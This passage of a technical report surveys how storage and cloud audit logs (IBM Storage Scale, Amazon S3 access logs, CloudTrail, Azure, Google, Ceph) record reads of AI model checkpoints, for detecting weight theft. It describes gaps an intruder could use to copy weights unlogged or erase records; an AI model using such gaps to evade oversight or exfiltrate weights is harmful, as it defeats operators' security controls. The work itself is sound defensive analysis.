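It is unclear whether the audit log's `CLOSE` records gained the same fields. An operator running version 5.2 or later can check by reading part of a large test file and looking at the resulting record. If the fields are present, the log can be used to distinguish an evaluation job's 2 GB read from a full copy of the shard. Otherwise, it shows no more about the amount read than a Lustre changelog does.

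### How the audit fileset protects the records

A node's current log file is append-only, so programs can add records but not change existing ones. When the node starts a new file, Storage Scale compresses the old one and makes it immutable for a retention period that the administrator chooses. The default was 365 days in version 5.0.4, according to *mmaudit command*, IBM's manual page for the command that controls auditing.

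This comes close to RAND's level 2 requirement, which a Lustre changelog cannot meet by itself. However, in version 5.0.4, IBM created the audit fileset in a "noncompliant" mode, in which root, the administrator account with full rights on a machine, can change a log file's expiry date to free up space and then delete the file. According to IBM's later introduction, the administrator can choose a compliant fileset instead, and Hannappel and colleagues recommend one for a finance department that must keep its records for two years. Root can also turn auditing off, though existing records then become immutable and keep their retention period.

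By default, the audit fileset is part of the file system it audits, so if that file system fails, both the checkpoints and the log become unavailable. In version 5.0.5, Storage Scale generated no events for activity inside the audit fileset, so an intruder could read the log to learn what the defenders know without the read being recorded there. A copy on a separate system would survive a failure of the file system, and that system could log who reads the copy.

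An operator can also notice fairly easily when records stop arriving. Storage Scale's health monitoring raises alerts about the part of the daemon that produces events, and a diagnostic command shows statistics about those events.

### Defects that damaged or degraded records

In September 2024, IBM warned customers of a defect that could destroy part of the log. Storage Scale normally compresses a log file only after the daemon has finished writing to it. If a user compressed the audit fileset before then, the files still in use, likely one on each node at any moment, could become corrupted beyond recovery. The defect affects versions 5.1.0.0 to 5.1.9.4 and 5.2.0.0 to 5.2.0.1 when auditing is on. IBM fixed it in 5.1.9.5 and 5.2.1.0, and advises sites that cannot upgrade yet to avoid compressing the audit logs.

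This can happen by accident. IBM's entry for the defect in the 5.1 series lists a compression policy as a trigger, and a policy meant to save space across a whole file system might unintentionally include the audit fileset. An investigator who finds damaged log files from an affected version can check the node's system log for the error IBM describes, an invalid disk data structure with error code 113. This error would point to the defect rather than to tampering, although an intruder with sufficient rights could have started the compression on purpose.

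IBM reports that before a fix to version 5.1.2, file names containing a line break or a backslash produced invalid JSON. The records were intact, but analysis software could not interpret them. Someone searching old logs should therefore check whether the software silently skipped records it could not read. Another fault, fixed in 5.2.1.1, could crash the daemon. IBM suggested disabling auditing as a workaround, so a gap in a log from that time may be the result of that workaround rather than wrongdoing.

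### Which machines and protocols the log covers

Storage Scale generates events in the file system itself, so the log covers programs on a node that mounts it directly, including those run by root. The log also covers machines outside the cluster that access the files through NFS or SMB, two standard protocols for sharing files over a network. These records can be less informative because they contain the name of the node that exports the files instead of that of the user's machine.

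For NFS, the record can also contain the client's address, but only if the site uses the Ganesha NFS server. The field is empty for the kernel's NFS server and for SMB, so a record of a shard read over SMB does not identify the machine that received the data. Storage Scale tries to record the file's path for NFS access, but IBM does not guarantee it.

Even with Ganesha, client addresses could disappear from the log during long workloads until someone restarted the NFS server. IBM fixed this in version 5.2.2.1. Training jobs often run for weeks, so missing addresses in a log from an earlier version are weak evidence of tampering.

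Storage Scale can now also serve files through the S3 protocol. The version 5.0.5 requirements list full audit support only for direct access, Ganesha and SMB, and describe support for other protocols as limited. An operator who serves checkpoints through S3 should fetch a test file and check what appears in the log.

Many sites keep their storage in one cluster and their computing machines in another, which mounts the file system remotely. IBM's *Requirements and limitations for file audit logging* warned that in version 5.0.0 remote mounts worked but the log did not fully cover access through them. By version 5.0.4, the audit command could update the audit policies of existing file systems so that remotely mounted ones also generated events. Hannappel and colleagues give the example of a university whose storage cluster audits the file systems that four departments mount on their own clusters.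 IBM's *File audit logging issues with remotely mounted file systems* describes an `mmlsfs` option that an administrator of the computing cluster can use to check whether a remote file system is under audit.

File audit logging is unavailable on Windows and on AIX, IBM's version of Unix, according to IBM's June 2025 support table, which covers version 5.2.3.1. A Windows or AIX machine that mounts the checkpoint file system directly could therefore read the weights without producing a record. The simplest remedy is not to mount the file system on those machines.

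Older documentation also excludes nodes that run SUSE Linux Enterprise Server, but the 2025 table no longer lists auditing among the features missing from that system. The table also does not list it as missing on ARM machines, for which IBM has tested Linux kernels made for Nvidia hardware. Such nodes may load checkpoints in an AI cluster, so it would be worth testing one briefly before relying on its log.

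File audit logging depends on the licence. In version 5.0.5, only the Advanced, Data Management, Developer and Erasure Code editions included it.

### Clustered watch folder

File audit logging stores events in the cluster, while clustered watch folder sends them out as they happen. IBM's *Spectrum Scale 5.0.3* (2019) presents clustered watch folder, introduced in that version, as an extension of file audit logging and an older watch folder feature. The nodes send events to a Kafka queue that the customer runs. IBM removed a separate queue from file audit logging in 5.1.0, but the 6.0.1 documentation still describes the customer-run one.

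The main purpose is automation. For example, a program can wait for the event that signals a newly written file has closed, then move the file to cheaper storage. DESY used file events this way to copy experimental data, and usually finished a copy within a few tens of milliseconds of the file closing. It kept its scheduled scan as a fallback because the event-driven copy sometimes failed.

The stream could still help protect weights. IBM's *Introduction to watch folder*, which describes the older feature, lists an event for reading a file, which the audit log lacks, and another for closing a file that a program had not opened for writing. In Hannappel's test, clustered watch folder also reported each read, apparently with a running total of bytes. If the Kafka queue runs on machines outside the cluster, an intruder who takes over a storage node also cannot delete events that the node has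 already sent.

Events can still be lost. Hannappel and colleagues advise administrators to install the required Kafka library on every node that can generate events, and to check that the queue can handle the workload. A restart in which hundreds of machines load 1,000 shards would put a heavy load on the queue. Storage Scale can also disable a watch automatically, so an operator who relies on the stream needs an alert for that. The queue is not an archive, so a site that wants to search last month's reads must save the events elsewhere or also run file audit logging.

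## S3 server access logs and similar request logs

Server access logging in Amazon S3 records the web requests that clients make to a bucket, the named container where S3 keeps objects. Administrators turn logging on separately for each bucket. Each record includes the number of bytes S3 sent in reply, which a Lustre changelog never includes and IBM's audit log may not. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs S3, does not guarantee that it will deliver a record of every request.

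### From a web request to a log line

S3 creates one record per request. According to AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*, S3 periodically collects the records, consolidates them and delivers them to a destination the administrator chooses. The client gets its data whether or not the record is later delivered.

Suppose the evaluation job from the earlier examples loads a 14 GB shard from S3 in parts of 100 MB. One of these requests would leave a line that begins like this, with invented values and a shortened owner ID:

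`4be1c09d train-ckpt [11/Mar/2026:09:14:02 +0000] 198.51.100.17 arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/eval/run-7731 8C41D07B2EXAMPLE REST.GET.OBJECT step48000/shard0417 "GET /train-ckpt/step48000/shard0417 HTTP/1.1" 206 - 100000000 14000000000 1250 38`

The full line has 27 fields, and AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* explains each one. The table shows the fields that matter most to an investigator.

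| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | `11/Mar/2026:09:14:02 +0000` | When S3 received the request |
| Remote IP | `198.51.100.17` | Apparent network address of the requester |
| Requester | `…assumed-role/eval/run-7731` | Role and session that made the request |
| Request ID | `8C41D07B2EXAMPLE` | Unique identifier of the request |
| Operation | `REST.GET.OBJECT` | Fetching an object |
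| Key | `step48000/shard0417` | Name of the object |
| HTTP status | `206` | Success, with part of the object |
| Bytes sent | `100000000` | Data in the response, without protocol overhead |
| Object size | `14000000000` | Size of the whole object |
| Total time | `1250` | Milliseconds from receiving the request to sending the last byte |
| Source Region (last field) | `us-east-1` | AWS Region from which the request came |

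An investigator can answer all six questions from this one line, including how much the job read. If the job fetches only the 2 GB of weights in the shard, the log will contain 20 lines whose bytes-sent fields add up to 2 GB, while copying the whole shard produces 140 lines that add up to 14 GB.

The log has no field for the position of the bytes within the object, so a total of 14 GB could also come from a faulty program that fetched the same 100 MB repeatedly. If the software asks for a numbered part in the URL, the log does show which part it requested, because S3 logs the URL.

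The logged times help reconstruct how data was copied. The example request moved 100 MB in 1.25 seconds, or 80 MB a second. At that rate per request, fetching the 2 TB export one part at a time would take about seven hours, while fetching 100 parts at once would take about four minutes. In the faster copy, the logged requests would overlap in time.

### Who made the request, and from where

The requester in the example is a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited session. The last part of the field is the session's name. The AWS Security Blog decodes a log line from 2013 that records a request for an object called `files/secretformula`. Its requester field ends in `ADFS-Dev/bob@example.com`, so the session name identifies a person. Programs usually choose their own session names, so `run-7731` identifies a person only if the scheduler recorded who submitted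 that run.

An operator can add this kind of information to the request. S3 ignores any URL parameter whose name begins with `x-` but still records it in the log, so the loading software could append `x-submitter=chen` to every request. As with Lustre's job identifier, the client supplies the value and could falsify it.

The log also shows how the caller authenticated. The value `QueryString` means that the request used a presigned URL, a signed link that anyone who has it can use until it expires. The requester field then identifies the credentials that signed the link, which may not belong to the person who used it. Such requests to a bucket of weights are worth investigating unless the site regularly uses presigned URLs.

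The remote address may belong to a proxy or firewall between the client and S3 rather than to the client itself. In February 2026, AWS added the source Region to help customers find costly requests between Regions, the geographical areas into which it divides its data centres (AWS, 2026). The field also helps defenders notice unusual requests, such as a fetch of a shard from `us-west-2` when all of a company's training machines are in `us-east-1`.

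This field contains a dash for downloads to machines outside AWS, but also for requests over AWS's private connections, PrivateLink and Direct Connect. A company whose own cluster reads checkpoints over such a connection therefore has to use the remote address to tell its legitimate reads from outside downloads. The new field also made every line longer, so an operator should check that older analysis software still reads the log correctly.

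### Copies inside S3 and failed requests

S3 can copy an object from one bucket to another without the data passing through the client that requested the copy. AWS logs such a copy as two records, one for reading the original and one for writing the duplicate. The read is logged as `REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET`, so an investigator who searched only for `REST.GET.OBJECT` would miss a complete copy of the weights. A safer search also includes every operation with `COPY` in its name.

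Refused requests appear with status 403 and the error code `AccessDenied`. S3 does not log two kinds of failed request: those too malformed for it to identify the bucket, and those sent to the wrong Region, if the Region opened after 20 March 2019. These gaps could hide a failed first attempt at access, but they don't hide successful reads.

### What best-effort delivery means for a missing line

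AWS delivers the log on a "best-effort basis". If the bucket is configured properly, most records arrive within a few hours, but a record may arrive much later, twice or not at all. AWS says records are rarely lost but gives no rate, and it warns that the log "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests".

A missing line is therefore weak evidence that nobody made a particular request. If the log has no lines from a large copy, that is stronger evidence that the copy didn't happen, because a large copy takes many requests. Suppose S3 lost one record in a thousand, each independently of the others. A small file fetched in a single request would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving no trace in the log. Copying the export takes 20,000 requests. About 20 of those would be missing from the log, but the chance of all 20,000 being missing would be practically zero.

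Log records may go missing together. S3 consolidates records into log files before delivering them, and copying a checkpoint with many parallel requests may take only minutes, so all the records of the copy could be in a few files. If those files never arrive, or if someone has removed S3's permission to write to the log bucket, the log may contain no sign of the copy.

If the log shows no large unexplained read, an investigator should check that it recorded the routine reads from the same hours before treating this as evidence that none happened. If an evaluation job fetched 20,000 parts and the log has lines for nearly all of them, log delivery was working, and the absence of any other large read is meaningful evidence. If the routine reads are missing too, the log doesn't support a conclusion either way. An operator can prepare by having a program fetch a small test object every minute,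 so that missing lines for those fetches reveal a gap in delivery.

AWS's billing data offers another check, since its usage reports may include requests missing from the log. A bucket with 60,000 billed requests but only 40,000 log lines needs an explanation, though the reports don't show which part of a shard somebody read.

Losing some log lines also distorts totals. With 20 lines missing, the bytes-sent fields for the export would add up to 1,998 GB instead of 2,000 GB, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the thief lacked the last 2 GB. Duplicate lines raise the total, but the analyst can use their request IDs to remove them.

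The log arrives a few hours late, which makes it unsuitable for stopping a theft in progress, since the copying may finish long before the first record appears. According to AWS's *How do I see who accessed my Amazon S3 buckets and objects?*, the company's audit service, CloudTrail, delivers records of object reads every five minutes. CloudTrail also gives more detail about who made each request and lets users check its log files for tampering.

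### Delivery to a bucket or to CloudWatch Logs

S3's original delivery route puts the logs into another bucket as text files. Delivery is free, and the customer pays only to store the files. The destination bucket must be in the same account and Region as the bucket being logged. It cannot have a default retention period or Object Lock, which stops people from deleting or overwriting objects for a set time.

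An intruder with sufficient rights in the account could read the weights and then delete the log files that recorded the access. These logs alone therefore fall short of RAND's level 2 requirement for a log that nobody can edit. Operators can reduce the risk by copying each log file to a locked bucket in a different account as soon as it arrives.

In June 2026, AWS added delivery of S3 server access logs to CloudWatch Logs, its paid service for storing and searching logs. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026), this is available in all Regions except those in China and the GovCloud Regions for US government work. Operators can set alarms on the records, encrypt them with keys they manage, and mirror them to tables for database queries. A bucket's logs can go to CloudWatch Logs and to an S3 bucket at the same time.

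The records are also available in CloudWatch Logs. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* describes each one as a JSON object with named fields such as `bytes_sent_size`, so an analyst can search them without first writing software to parse lines of text. However, the requester in its sample record is a role without a session name. A site that uses session names to identify people should check that its CloudWatch records include them before it stops keeping the text files.

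For checkpoint storage, the most valuable feature is that operators can collect the records in a separate account, where an intruder who has taken over the training account can't delete them. AWS's *Delivering server access logs to CloudWatch Logs* explains how to combine records from many accounts and how an organisation can use a rule to turn on logging across all its accounts. Its sample template keeps records for 180 days, which is too short if a company first suspects a theft a year later, for example when a copy of its model turns up elsewhere.

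AWS gives a delivery time of a few hours for server access logs whether they go to CloudWatch or to an S3 bucket, and it warns that records may be late or missing either way. The instant querying that AWS advertises for CloudWatch covers only records that have arrived. An alarm on a sudden rise in bytes sent may therefore go off hours after someone has finished copying a checkpoint.

S3 server access logging works only for general purpose buckets. A training cluster might instead keep its checkpoints in S3 directory buckets, which are designed for fast access, and the operator needs CloudTrail to log requests to those.

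### When new settings take effect

After an administrator turns on logging, S3 may log some of the requests in the next hour and miss others. Logging should therefore be on for at least an hour before anyone stores weights in a new bucket. If the administrator changes the log destination, S3 may keep sending some records to the old one for about an hour, so an investigator should search both.

On the CloudWatch route, the configuration takes 15 to 20 minutes to spread through AWS's systems, and the first records usually arrive within a few hours after that. AWS does not add records of earlier requests, so a company that turns on logging because it suspects a theft will find no record of that theft in the new log, although it may catch a second attempt. Turning off delivery to CloudWatch later does not delete existing records.

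### Request logs in other object stores

Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage, S3's main competitors, keep similar logs. So does Ceph, open-source storage software that organisations run on their own machines and that accepts S3-style requests.

| Request log | On by default | Delivery guaranteed | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 server access log | No | No | Yes |
| Google usage log | No | No stated guarantee | Yes |
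| Azure resource log | No | No | Yes |
| Ceph operations log | No | No | Yes |
| Ceph bucket log | No | Not for reads | Has a field, which may be empty |

Google's usage log contains the client's network address but not the requester's identity, which is a serious gap for an investigator. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* describes the log as covering all requests to a bucket. Google writes a file for each hour, typically 15 minutes after the hour ends, which is faster than S3, whose logs take a few hours to arrive. Google recommends Cloud Audit Logs, its counterpart to CloudTrail, for most purposes, but suggests usage logs to customers who want the size of each response. An operator may need to keep both logs and match them by object and time to establish who read a shard and how much they received.

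Azure's resource log records partial reads in the most detail. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists one field for the response size and another, `downloadRange`, for the range of bytes requested. For example, `bytes=0-1023` means the first 1,024 bytes of the object. An investigator can combine the ranges to work out whether someone fetched a whole shard or the same piece many times, which is usually impossible with S3's log.

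Azure's log can include the user's name if the person reading the data signed in with a personal login. If they used an account key, a secret that gives access to the whole storage account, the log shows only which of the account's keys it was and a hash of it, so anyone who had the key could have made the request.

According to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, administrators must create a diagnostic setting for each resource they want to log. The setting for a checkpoint store must include the `StorageRead` category. Azure stores log records temporarily and retries failed deliveries, but some records can still be lost.

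Ceph has two request logs. The older one, the operations log, is off by default. Ceph's documentation describes it as recording successful operations, so operators should test whether it also records refused attempts. Ceph can send the records to another program through a local connection, but it drops records if that program reads too slowly and more than 5 MiB of them accumulate. This could happen when hundreds of machines load a checkpoint during a restart, and records of other reads at that time could be lost too.

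A proxy in front of Ceph can also hide client addresses from the log. According to the Launchpad bug report *centralized logging is missing due to rgw_enable_ops_log*, every record will show 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, unless the administrator configures where Ceph looks for the original address.

The newer log arrived with Ceph's Tentacle release. Ceph's *Bucket Logging* describes a record format based on Amazon's and two modes of operation. In journal mode, Ceph writes the record before it completes the operation, and for most operations it returns an error if it cannot write the record. Journal mode covers only changes, such as writing and deleting objects, which limits its use for protecting weights. Only standard mode records reads. In that mode, Ceph writes the record after the operation, and the client sees no error if logging fails. If the log bucket reaches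 its storage quota, Ceph keeps serving reads without recording them, so operators need an alert well before then.

In Ceph's sample record of a read, the bytes-sent field contains a dash, although the object was 512 bytes long. An operator should fetch a test object of known size to check what the log records. Unlike S3, Ceph allows the log bucket to have Object Lock and a default retention period, and to belong to another account. Ceph's bucket log therefore comes closer to RAND's level 2 requirement than S3's text files do.

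By default, Ceph makes new records visible in the log bucket after five minutes, but only when another record follows. If a bucket gets few requests, such as one holding a finished model nobody is using, the records of a theft could therefore stay hidden indefinitely. Before concluding that nobody has read the files, an investigator should run Ceph's flush command, which moves all pending records to the log bucket.

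## CloudTrail data events and similar audit logs

CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, records the calls that people and programs make to AWS services. It can log all reads of objects in S3, but only after an administrator turns on logging for them. With the default settings, a company may therefore have CloudTrail records of who configured its checkpoint bucket but not of who read the weights.

### Management events and data events

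CloudTrail treats configuration changes, such as creating a bucket or editing its access policy, as management events. It treats operations on objects, such as fetching one with `GetObject` or writing one with `PutObject`, as data events. CloudTrail logs management events from the day a customer opens an account, and the console shows the last 90 days of them in Event history. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail does not log data events by default, and Event history never includes them.

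To keep data events, an administrator must create either a trail, which delivers them as compressed JSON files to an S3 bucket, or an event data store, which holds them for database queries. AWS charges extra for both. Someone who checks only Event history after a suspected theft will find no reads, even if a trail has saved months of them to its S3 bucket.

Management events can still help when nobody had turned on data event logging. If the thief gained access by changing the bucket's policy, CloudTrail's Event history should show who changed it and when, but not what anyone read afterwards.

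### Selecting the checkpoint reads

Administrators choose data events with selectors, which are rules that an event must match before CloudTrail logs it. AWS's *Logging data events* lists the fields that a selector can test. For the bucket `train-ckpt` from the earlier example, a selector for training checkpoints could have these two conditions:

| Field | Operator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `resources.type` | equals | `AWS::S3::Object` |
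| `resources.ARN` | starts with | `arn:aws:s3:::train-ckpt/step` |

The ARN is AWS's full name for a resource, here the bucket's name followed by the object's key. The selector matches `step48000/shard0417` and every other shard whose key begins with `step`. It does not match `export/part001`, so if the conversion job writes the finished model to `export/` in the same bucket, CloudTrail will not log reads of the model's files, which are the ones a thief wants most. Shortening the value to `arn:aws:s3:::train-ckpt/` covers the whole bucket.

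A selector can also limit logging to reads or to writes. In one of AWS's examples, a trail covers only writes to objects whose keys begin with `my-images`. CloudTrail logs the deletion of one of these images but not a `GetObject` call for another. With this setting on a checkpoint bucket, CloudTrail would log many saves and deletions of shards but no reads, much like a Lustre changelog with its default mask.

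Filtering on another field, `userIdentity.arn`, can exclude calls by particular identities. The training job's role is an obvious candidate because CloudTrail writes one event per request, and a restart that fetches 14 TB in 100 MB parts makes 140,000 requests. But CloudTrail would then also record no data events for a thief using that role's credentials. Lustre's advice to stop recording activity from backup machines carries the same risk.

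AWS offers a template that logs all object operations in every current and future bucket in an account. But if the trail covers a single Region, the template applies only to buckets in that Region, so a backup of the weights in another Region needs a separate trail or one that covers all Regions.

AWS advises against logging data events for the bucket that receives the trail's own log files, because each delivery would create another event to deliver. Sending the files to a bucket in a different account avoids this loop. It also protects the files from an intruder in the training account, as it does for server access logs.

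### The record of one read

The evaluation job's request for part of a shard, shown in the previous section's server access log, would also produce a `GetObject` event. The table shows the event's main fields, with invented values. The layout follows AWS's samples, except for the byte count field, which appears in a real S3 event printed in *Two Python functions for getting CloudTrail events*.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
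|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | `2026-03-11T09:14:03Z` | When S3 completed the request |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | Operation |
| `userIdentity.type` | `AssumedRole` | The caller used a role's temporary credentials |
| `userIdentity.arn` | `…assumed-role/eval/run-7731` | Role and session |
| `userIdentity.accessKeyId` | `ASIAEXAMPLE7731` | Identifier of the credentials |
| `creationDate` (session) | `2026-03-11T08:58:40Z` | When the session began |
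| `mfaAuthenticated` (session) | `false` | Whether the caller had used a second login factor |
| `sourceIPAddress` | `198.51.100.17` | Apparent network address of the caller |
| `requestParameters.key` | `step48000/shard0417` | Name of the object |
| `bytesTransferredOut` | `100000000` | Data that S3 sent |
| `requestID` | `8C41D07B2EXAMPLE` | Identifier that S3 gave the request |
| `recipientAccountId` | `123456789012` | Account that received this copy of the event |

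The server access log also contains the role and session, but the CloudTrail event adds the credentials' identifier and the session's start time. These details help identify who used a shared role. A program or person takes on a role through a call named `AssumeRole`, which CloudTrail logs as a separate event, so an investigator can often trace the credentials' identifier back to whoever started the session. In the sample events in AWS's *Logging with CloudTrail for S3 Files*, the session name is the identifier of a virtual machine. In that case, the investigator can find out whose job was running on the machine only from the scheduler's records.

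CloudTrail's timestamp gives the time a request ended, by the clock of the AWS machine that served it, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. The server access log gives the time S3 received the request. The two times differ by about a second for a 100 MB part, but would differ by almost three minutes if a program fetched the whole 14 GB shard in one request at the same 80 MB a second. Matching the two logs by request ID is therefore safer than matching them by time. Investigators also have to sort the events, because CloudTrail writes them to its files in no particular order.

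The byte count is the least dependable field in the table. It is in the `additionalEventData` block, which AWS describes as optional and variable in content. CloudTrail also omits the block's contents if they exceed 28 KB, so a missing count does not mean that S3 sent nothing. Where counts are present, an investigator can add them up, as with the bytes-sent field of the server access log.

### CloudTrail and server access logs compared

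AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging operations on objects, though a site can run both logs. The table below draws mainly on the comparison in AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, but the rows on identity and bytes come from the record formats.

| Property | CloudTrail data events | S3 server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity | Role, session, credentials and start of session | Role and usually session |
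| Delivery | Every 5 minutes | Within a few hours |
| Requests with invalid credentials | No | Yes |
| Redirected requests (status 301) | No | Yes, with exceptions for newer Regions |
| Requests refused for lack of permission | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes sent | Where present | Yes |
| Object size and duration of request | No | Yes |
| Deletions by an expiry rule | No | Yes |
| Logging for selected prefixes only | Yes | No |
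| Detection of altered log files | Yes | No |

The row on invalid credentials matters when somebody tries stolen keys. If the company has already revoked a key, S3 rejects the request before checking permissions, and the request appears in the server access log but not in CloudTrail. If the key still works but lacks permission to read the shard, both logs should contain the refusal. CloudTrail also logs anonymous requests, so it would show reads of a bucket that somebody had made public by mistake.

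CloudTrail does not record object sizes, but an investigator can easily get them from a list of the shards and their sizes, as long as the list was made before the training job deleted the shards. If an expiry rule removed old checkpoints, CloudTrail does not record when, and the investigator may have to look for the deletion time in the server access log.

Neither log covers requests refused by the policy of a VPC endpoint. Such an endpoint is a private connection between a customer's network in AWS and a service such as S3, and its policy can restrict which buckets people can reach through it. This helps prevent people from copying weights to an outsider's bucket. But when the policy blocks a request, S3 sends no record to the bucket's owner or to the account that made the request, so the defenders may never learn that someone tried. CloudTrail has a separate category, network activity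 events, for calls through endpoints. An operator who relies on endpoint policies should turn it on and make a forbidden test request to see whether the refusal is recorded. Successful reads through an endpoint appear in both logs.

### How long events take to arrive

AWS says CloudTrail usually delivers data events in five minutes but does not guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today*, measured the delay at Tracebit, a company that places decoys in its customers' AWS accounts and monitors CloudTrail for access to them. He subtracted the time of each event from the time CloudTrail wrote the file containing it. His data covered one week of activity in all of Tracebit's own accounts but excluded its customers' accounts.

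The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within slightly more than five minutes. Fewer than one event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Cox found nothing unusual about the events that were several hours late.

Cox also compared Tracebit's busiest Region with its quietest. Delays in the busiest Region were spread evenly up to five minutes and averaged 2 minutes 44 seconds, while nearly every event in the quietest took five minutes. He concluded that CloudTrail probably opens a buffer when an event comes in, collects further events for five minutes, and then writes them all to a file. To test this, he took 1,000 events from each account and Region and compared each event's delay with the time since the first event in its file. The results fitted his explanation well.

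If checkpoint reads behave similarly, most records of a theft would be available within about five minutes. That is far sooner than a server access log would arrive, but it may be too late to interrupt a thief who copies the export in four minutes. Six or seven of the 20,000 events from such a copy might take more than ten minutes to arrive, so a byte total calculated the same morning could be slightly low.

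Cox's figures come from a single company in 2023, and he cautions that other workloads may give different results. His method measures the delay of events that CloudTrail delivered, so it cannot detect any that were never delivered, a limit he does not discuss. The small test fetch recommended for server access logs is therefore worth running for CloudTrail as well. If Cox's explanation is right, the fetch should also shorten the average delay in a quiet Region, because a buffer would usually be open already when a suspicious read came in. Cox raised this possibility but had not tried it.

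### How validation reveals altered log files

An intruder who could write to the log bucket might delete the file that records the reads, or edit the events in it. CloudTrail's log file validation makes both changes detectable. It uses hashes, short strings that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

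Every hour, CloudTrail writes a digest file to the bucket. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that the digest lists the log files delivered during that hour, each with the hash of its contents. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key that only AWS holds and stores the signature with the file. Anyone can use the matching public key, which AWS publishes, to confirm that the digest came from CloudTrail and has not changed since. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous digest, so the files form a chain.

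If an intruder deletes the log file with the evaluation job's reads from 09:14, the digest for that hour still lists the file, so a check finds it missing. If the intruder also removes the file's name from the digest, the digest's signature no longer matches. If the intruder deletes the digest as well, the next digest still refers to it. AWS provides a command that checks the chain of digests and reports log files and digests that someone has changed or removed.

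CloudTrail writes a digest even for an hour in which it delivered no log files, so an investigator can be confident that none were deleted. If a training job is known to have loaded a checkpoint during that hour, an empty digest suggests that the trail was not set to log the reads.

CloudTrail produces no digests while validation is off or logging is stopped, and the first digest afterwards has no link to an earlier one. In AWS's example, validation is off from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January. The log files from those eight days may be genuine, but nothing proves it, and AWS's validation command checks only log files that a digest lists. If an intruder stopped logging altogether, there should be a record of that, because CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the order to stop.

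A chain can also break without tampering. After a fault in the bucket's permissions or in CloudTrail itself, digests may arrive late and out of order. CloudTrail also issues supplementary digests for log files that it left out of the original ones because of processing delays. Before treating a missing digest as evidence of tampering, an investigator should check the trail's status, which lists delivery errors.

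Validation covers only what CloudTrail wrote, so it cannot reveal a read that no selector matched. A valid signature also does not show that the person named in an event made the request, since someone else may have used stolen credentials. Validation cannot restore a deleted file, so to meet RAND's level 2 requirement for a log that nobody can edit, an operator must also prevent deletion. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests protecting the digests with a setting that requires a second login factor to delete them, and the log files need the same protection. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for new trails. Administrators who create a trail from the command line, however, have to request it with an option.

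### Reads and copies across accounts

Large companies often divide their work among many AWS accounts, so the account that reads a checkpoint may not be the one that owns the bucket. CloudTrail can deliver the event to both accounts. In one of AWS's examples, Mary fetches an object from a bucket in another account. The event goes to her trail, because she made the call, and to the bucket owner's trail. Bob also has access to the bucket, but he does not receive the event, even though his trail logs all S3 buckets.

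The trail that matters for protecting weights is the one in the account that owns the bucket. If a company logs data events only in the accounts that run its training jobs, a read by a contractor's account will appear only in the contractor's logs, if at all. With a suitable trail, the bucket's owner receives the event even if a different account owns the object. The account that made the request normally receives it too, although AWS redacts or omits some refused requests.

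Copies inside S3 are harder to assess. AWS's cross-account examples cover requests for an object in one bucket, but a copy has a source and a destination, which may belong to different accounts. In the server access log, the read part of a copy has its own operation name, and a CloudTrail selector restricted to `GetObject` could similarly miss copies. Selecting all operations on the checkpoint bucket is better. Copying a small test object to another account will then show what event the source bucket's owner receives and how much detail it contains.

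S3 can replicate a bucket by automatically copying its new objects to another bucket. AWS mentions an `InitiateReplication` event for this. Setting up replication changes the bucket's configuration, so it is a management event, which CloudTrail logs by default. An unfamiliar replication rule on a checkpoint bucket deserves immediate attention, because every later checkpoint would be copied without anyone having to fetch it.

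### Directory buckets

S3 offers no server access logs for directory buckets, which belong to the S3 Express One Zone storage class. CloudTrail can log reads from them, though AWS's documentation has been inconsistent about this. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024) announced in July of that year that customers could log object operations, including `GetObject`, wherever the storage class was available. In September 2025, the edition of *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* for AWS's Chinese Regions still described this as unsupported, but that page was probably out of date. By June 2026, *Logging with Amazon CloudTrail for directory buckets*, also from the Chinese Regions' documentation, and *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, from AWS's main documentation, confirmed that a trail can log these reads.

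However, the administrator has to select data events for directory buckets separately, because objects in those buckets have their own resource type, `AWS::S3Express::Object`, which the selector shown earlier does not match. If a company moved its checkpoints to a directory bucket to speed up restarts and left its trail unchanged, the trail would not record reads of those checkpoints after the move.

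### Reads through S3 Files

S3 Files, which AWS launched in April 2026, lets machines mount an S3 bucket as a file system, so training software can open a shard by its path as it would on Lustre. CloudTrail logs the creation and mounting of these file systems, but according to AWS's *Monitoring and auditing S3 Files*, S3 Files does not log data events such as file reads and writes.

Most reads of weights through S3 Files should still leave a record. AWS's *Working with Amazon S3 Files* describes a layer of fast storage in front of the bucket, intended mainly for small files. Reads of 1 MiB or more normally go straight to the bucket, as do reads of any data that the fast storage does not hold. AWS bills these as ordinary S3 fetches, so a trail that covers the bucket's objects should log them as `GetObject` events. Reads of a 14 GB shard would therefore normally be logged, while reads of a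 small configuration file next to it might not be.

New checkpoints are an exception because a program writes to the fast storage first, and S3 Files copies the data to the bucket afterwards. Until the copy is finished, S3 Files serves the data from the fast storage, and those reads should leave no event in the bucket's trail. AWS's *Performance specifications* give a maximum copying speed of 2,700 MB a second per file system. At that rate, the 14 TB example checkpoint would take about an hour and a half to reach the bucket. The machines themselves would have to log reads of the newest shards during that time.

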